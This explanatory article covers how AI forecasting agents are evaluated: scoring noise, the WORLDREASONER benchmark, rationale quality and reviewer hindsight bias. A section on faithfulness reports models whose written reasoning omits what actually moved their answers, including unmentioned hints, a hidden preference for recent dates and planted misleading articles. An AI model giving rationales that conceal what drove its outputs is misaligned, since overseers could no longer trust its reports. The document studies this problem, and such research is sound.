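Even when one run notices something important, averaging the forecasts can hide it. FutureSearch calculates that if only 5% of runs turn up a particular finding, it takes 14 runs to have an even chance of seeing it. Suppose one of the 14 finds it and forecasts 90%, while the others forecast 30%. The average is 34%, so the finding has almost no effect unless a supervisor investigates why that run disagrees.

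## Does sound reasoning go with a correct forecast?

A single outcome is weak evidence about the reasoning behind a forecast. If an event has a 20% chance, a forecaster who says 20% has done as well as anyone could. But the event still happens one time in five, and that forecast then gets a Brier score of 0.64. A forecaster who said 60% for bad reasons would score 0.16 and look much better.

Smaller differences take many questions to detect. Suppose one forecaster says 20% and another says 30% for each of a series of events that each have a 20% chance of happening. The first forecaster's score is better by 0.01 on average, but on any single question it is either better by 0.05 or worse by 0.15. It therefore takes about 250 independent questions for the average lead to reach twice its standard error.

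Liptay and colleagues had their Opus 4.6 agent forecast each of 200 difficult questions eight times. On 89 of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. Some of these may have been good forecasts that looked bad only because the outcome was unlikely, but the researchers can't tell which.

A badly reasoned forecast can also turn out to be correct. The agent that gave a 72% chance of a second Nigerian lecturers' strike had dropped an important condition from its notes. If the union had called a new strike anyway, the same trace would have scored 0.08, and the experts would not have read it, because they reviewed only the agent's weakest forecasts.

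### Scoring sources and causes separately

Chi and colleagues designed *WORLDREASONER* to separate these cases. It has 345 resolved questions and three main scores:

- **Accuracy** is how often the agent's answer is correct.
- **Source precision** is the share of the agent's sources that also appear in a reference collection, which a program assembles after the outcome is known.
- **Key-event recall** applies to agents that submit a causal graph, a set of dated events with links from causes to effects. It is the share of the five most important events in a reference graph that also appear in the agent's graph, with similar wording and a date within seven days.

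Six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4, forecast 120 of the questions, normally from a date halfway through the forecasting window. After the researchers removed questions that a model might remember from training, 525 forecasts remained in each setting. All figures are percentages.

| Setting | Accuracy | Source precision | Key-event recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 58.7 | – | – |
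| Graph, no search | 56.6 | – | 4.9 |
| Search | 68.8 | 62.9 | – |
| Search and graph | 64.4 | 58.5 | 9.8 |
| Search and graph, one day before resolution | 74.7 | 68.4 | 14.4 |

Search raised accuracy by 10 points, and adding a graph to search lowered it by 4. All six models lost accuracy with the graph, but the total loss was only 23 correct answers out of 525. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell the most, from 67.3% to 58.2%, but that is a difference of five questions, and its Brier score hardly changed (0.181 to 0.182).

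Accuracy is a crude measure of probability forecasts. Yang and colleagues give the example of an event with a 60% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 60% and one who says 100% both count as predicting Yes, so they have the same accuracy, but their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40 (lower is better).

Chi and colleagues suggest that the graph doesn't help because the agent still has to weigh the events against each other and turn them into a probability. The table doesn't really establish their other conclusion, that drawing a graph helps agents recover key events. Searching doubled recall among agents that drew graphs, but agents that searched without drawing a graph received no recall score, so they may have noticed just as many of the events.

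Recall of 9.8% means that the average graph contained about 0.5 of the five key events. Recall is low partly because matching is strict, and it rises to 14.2% when paraphrases are accepted. Key events can also happen after the forecast date, and the agent would then have to predict both the event and its approximate date.

### Did correct forecasts use better sources?

When forecasts were made with search and a graph, source precision was 62.6% for correct forecasts and 48.0% for wrong ones, and key-event recall was 10.8% and 8.0% respectively. With search alone, source precision was nearly the same for correct and wrong forecasts (63.7% and 61.5%).

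The gap in source precision between right and wrong forecasts also varied a lot by model. With a graph, Gemini 3 Pro's source precision was 74.4% when its forecast was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. DeepSeek V4 Flash's source precision was slightly higher when it was wrong (60.0% against 56.4%), though it had only 21 wrong forecasts.

Even a large difference wouldn't prove that good sources produce correct forecasts. Well-covered events may be easier to forecast and have more relevant articles to cite. A more serious problem is that the reference collection is meant to explain an outcome the program has already been given. Suppose a ceasefire between Ardania and Velmark was unlikely but happened. The explanation would probably draw on articles about the pressures that led to it, so an agent that read mostly about the obstacles could be marked down for its sources as well as its answer.

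### How reliable are the reference graphs?

After each question resolved, one language-model agent collected articles and wrote an account of what had caused the outcome. A second agent turned the account into a graph. It gave each event a date, an estimated impact on the outcome and a confidence in that estimate. The key events were the five with the highest product of impact and confidence.

A program checked that every graph had more than 10 events, at least 20 sources and a causal chain of at least three steps. If a graph fell short, the agent added intermediate causes and tried again. These minimums may produce richer graphs, but they could also encourage the agent to pad a graph when the outcome has a simple cause.

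Human annotators reviewed 492 of the 8,087 events and accepted 336, or 68.3%. They rejected 113 for factual errors: in 60 cases the cited article didn't support the event, in 27 the date was wrong, and in 26 the annotators couldn't verify that the event had happened as described. They left the other 43 unresolved. If the rest of the events are similar, nearly a quarter contain a factual error, and an agent can lose credit for omitting an event that didn't happen.

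The annotators also judged whether each event was relevant to the outcome, but only after reading a report that explained the outcome. They didn't check every causal link or impact estimate. As an outside check, Chi and colleagues compared the graphs with Polymarket prices. For 75% of 81 questions, the overall price movement matched the direction the graph implied. For individual events, the match rate was only 60%, compared with about 50% by chance, though this may be partly because traders often react before an event happens.

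The reference graphs can therefore show that search helps agents find relevant events, but they are too rough for judging whether a particular forecast was well reasoned.

### What the stronger forecaster wrote about

Liptay and colleagues compared rationales without using the outcomes. They took ten habits of good forecasting from the training that Tetlock's Good Judgment Project gave to human forecasters. That training had improved accuracy by 6–12% in a randomised trial. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the ten habits by how prominent they were in each rationale. The table shows how often some of them ranked in the top three.

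| Habit | Stronger forecaster | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Considers how the forecast might turn out wrong | 37.8% | 9.5% | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| Considers other perspectives | 20.3% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Considers rare events | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Considers norms and procedures | 63.1% | 50.7% | 57.6% | 55.7% |
| Looks for information | 38.0% | 94.3% | 84.4% | 97.4% |

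The researchers conclude that the stronger forecaster is more aware of the limits of its knowledge. They may be right, but the comparison has several confounds, some of which they acknowledge. They imposed a structure on the stronger forecaster's rationales but not on the others'. A single model did all the ranking, and it saw only the final rationales, not the traces.

Ranking also complicates the comparison, because every rationale has exactly three habits in its top three, so if one drops out, another has to replace it. Looking for information was in the top three 56 points less often for the stronger forecaster than for Opus, perhaps only because the stronger forecaster's format left less room to describe searches. The first three habits in the table gained 46 points between them, and some of that gain could have come from the format alone.

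The stronger forecaster also averages several runs, receives forecasts for related questions and recalibrates its results. These differences could explain its better score even if its rationales did not affect its forecasts. A more controlled test would give two otherwise identical agents the same rationale format and tell only one to consider how it might be wrong.

### Do better rationales predict better forecasts?

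The largest study of this question, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), examined 55,463 human forecasts with written rationales from a tournament held between 2011 and 2015. GPT-4o scored each rationale for 60 patterns, such as statistical reasoning, oversimplification and extreme confidence. A statistical model combined the 60 scores into one quality score.

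The correlation between the quality of a rationale and accuracy was 0.19 for individual forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters over a season. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy, but luck affects single outcomes so much that no indicator could do very well. In tests of several indicators on later seasons, rationale quality predicted the accuracy of a single forecast slightly better than the forecaster's past record did (0.16 against 0.13), but the past record was clearly the better predictor over a whole season.

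Bad rationales were much easier to recognise than excellent ones. The researchers sorted the forecasts into nine groups by quality. The average Brier score relative to the crowd improved by 0.09 from the worst group to the third-worst, but by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. A reader can therefore use a rationale to reject a weak forecast more safely than to pick the best one.

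Human readers' ratings predicted forecast accuracy less well than GPT-4o's score did. On 5,190 rationales that other forecasters had rated for usefulness, the correlation with accuracy was 0.07 for the ratings and 0.23 for the score. The raters strongly preferred long rationales, although length had almost no relation to the accuracy of individual forecasts. But GPT-4o had an advantage because its input included the probability, which the raters couldn't see, and one of the most useful patterns was whether the forecast matched the rationale.

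These findings may not carry over to agents. Half of the human rationales had 35 words or fewer, and many weak ones probably looked weak. Language models write fluently whether or not they have a good argument, so their weak rationales may be harder to recognize.

Yang and colleagues had a language model rate the reasoning of five models on a five-point scale. GPT-5 had the best average rating (3.88) and the best Brier score (0.184), and Llama 4 Scout had the worst of both (2.68 and 0.219). The two rankings differed for the models in between, with Gemini 2.5 Flash second for reasoning but fourth for Brier score. Human raters who checked 170 of the predictions gave average scores within half a point of the rating model's. That is close agreement, but a difference of half a point could still change the order of the three middle models, whose average ratings were less than 0.2 points apart.

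### Does the written reasoning show what moved the forecast?

A model can give a sensible rationale that isn't the reason for its forecast. *Faithfulness* usually means how accurately a model's stated reasoning reflects what produced its answer. *RFEval* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if its position is consistent from beginning to end and altering the reasoning can change the model's subsequent conclusion.

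Language models often don't mention what influenced their answers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. Models trained to reason were still more faithful than models that weren't. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), models that compared two answers tended to prefer one labelled as recent, but rarely mentioned the date in their explanations. Forecasting agents see a date on nearly every article, so they might also prefer recent articles without saying so.

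An invented justification is harder to detect in forecasting than in mathematics, where a reader can check whether each step follows. As Li and colleagues point out, forecasting has no single correct line of reasoning to check against.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) directly tested a forecasting model for faithfulness. The model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, read news articles in its prompt, reasoned in writing, and gave an answer with a probability. The researchers changed the articles in two ways.

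First they removed one real article at a time. In 460 cases, this moved the average probability by more than 5 points. In 107 of those (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it normally did between runs on the same prompt. The true share may be lower, because each average came from only three runs, so some of the shifts could be due to chance.

Then they added one misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet, to each of 489 questions. On 81% of the questions, the model accepted the invented evidence and cited it. On 15%, it mentioned the article but resisted it. On only 12 questions (2.5%), the article affected the forecast without appearing in the reasoning.

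The model was therefore easy to mislead, but its rationale usually mentioned the article that had misled it. The two experiments measured changes in the reasoning differently, so their rates aren't comparable. Planted articles may also be more striking than real ones, and so more likely to be mentioned. An article may have influenced the forecast even if the rationale doesn't mention it.

A model may also settle on its answer before it reasons, so that the reasoning changes little. When Sarfati and colleagues made the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B answer immediately, it gave its usual answer on 67% of the test questions, with nearly the same confidence. Its accuracy was only 1.9 percentage points higher when it reasoned before answering.

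Both models are small, and they received their articles in advance. In a ReAct loop, the agent's written thoughts also lead to its next search, so they can change the forecast by changing the evidence. If the agent writes that it needs the date of the parliamentary vote and then looks it up, that thought can affect the forecast even if the final rationale is only a justification.

Developers can test a particular step by changing it. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses changes that should produce a specific new answer, which is a stricter test than checking whether the answer gets worse. In the ceasefire example, a developer could move the vote in the agent's notes from 27 to 17 November and change nothing else. With a five-day delay, the ceasefire could then start in time, so the probability should rise substantially. If it doesn't change, the agent isn't using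 the date, even if its rationale mentions it.

Sarfati and colleagues trained a small classifier on a model's internal activations to estimate whether its forecast was correct. When removing an article changed the forecast but not the reasoning, the classifier's estimate still moved in the same direction as the forecast 79% of the time. This method requires access to the activations, which outsiders don't have for proprietary models such as Claude or GPT.

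### What experts and models catch in a trace

Human experts are most useful for finding errors that require knowledge of people and institutions to spot. For example, the experts who worked with Liptay and colleagues recognised the Nigerian union leader's threat as a bargaining move. But expert review is slow and expensive, so they read less than a tenth of the agent's forecasts.

The researchers found serious errors in 18% of the bad forecasts they reviewed, but didn't review a sample of the agent's good forecasts for comparison. If 18% of the good ones contained similar errors, the errors would explain little about why the bad forecasts were bad. The researchers acknowledge that their review misses forecasts that were right for the wrong reason, and expect a fuller review to find errors behind some accurate forecasts too.

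Model reviewers are better suited to finding faults in the process. FutureSearch uses its Claude-based reviewer to look for badly configured prompts, conflicting instructions, searches that return gibberish, runs that stop by accident and confusion about dates. The reviewer can also test an explanation for a fault. When an agent stopped after finding data for only one month, the reviewer simulated further steps with altered prompts to find a fix.

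Most of these faults can be found without knowing the outcome, for example by checking whether a search ran or whether a dataset covers the required months. It is harder to judge whether an agent gave a politician's promise too much weight, and FutureSearch's two published examples don't test the reviewer on this. The company reports that the reviewer often finds problems its developers would have missed, but it doesn't say how many problems the reviewer misses or how many it reports wrongly.

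### Hindsight in the review

People who know how something turned out overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) summarises decades of research on this bias and cites recent work that found similar shifts in language models. A reviewer who knows that the Nigerian strike never happened will find the union's planned meeting more significant than it may have looked on 21 October.

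The comparison with a stronger forecaster that Liptay and colleagues used is only a partial safeguard against this.

Telling a model reviewer to ignore the outcome probably isn't enough. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested step-by-step reasoning and an explicit warning on one combination of model and task, and neither reduced the influence of an earlier evaluation on the model's score. Access to the evidence may not be enough either. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two model judges confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 database rows correctly, but the one that had first seen a false expert assessment still gave the agent a failing grade. Knowing that a forecast scored badly could affect a reviewer in much the same way.

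It is safer to hide the outcome until the reviewer has read the trace, listed its errors and given their own probability. If the reviewer is a model, the event must also happen after the model's training data ends.

Developers could also measure the bias. Jhang asks a model for a probability in separate conversations, some of which reveal the outcome. A developer could similarly give the same traces to two copies of a reviewer and tell only one how the questions resolved. The developer would then need to recheck any error that only the informed copy reports.
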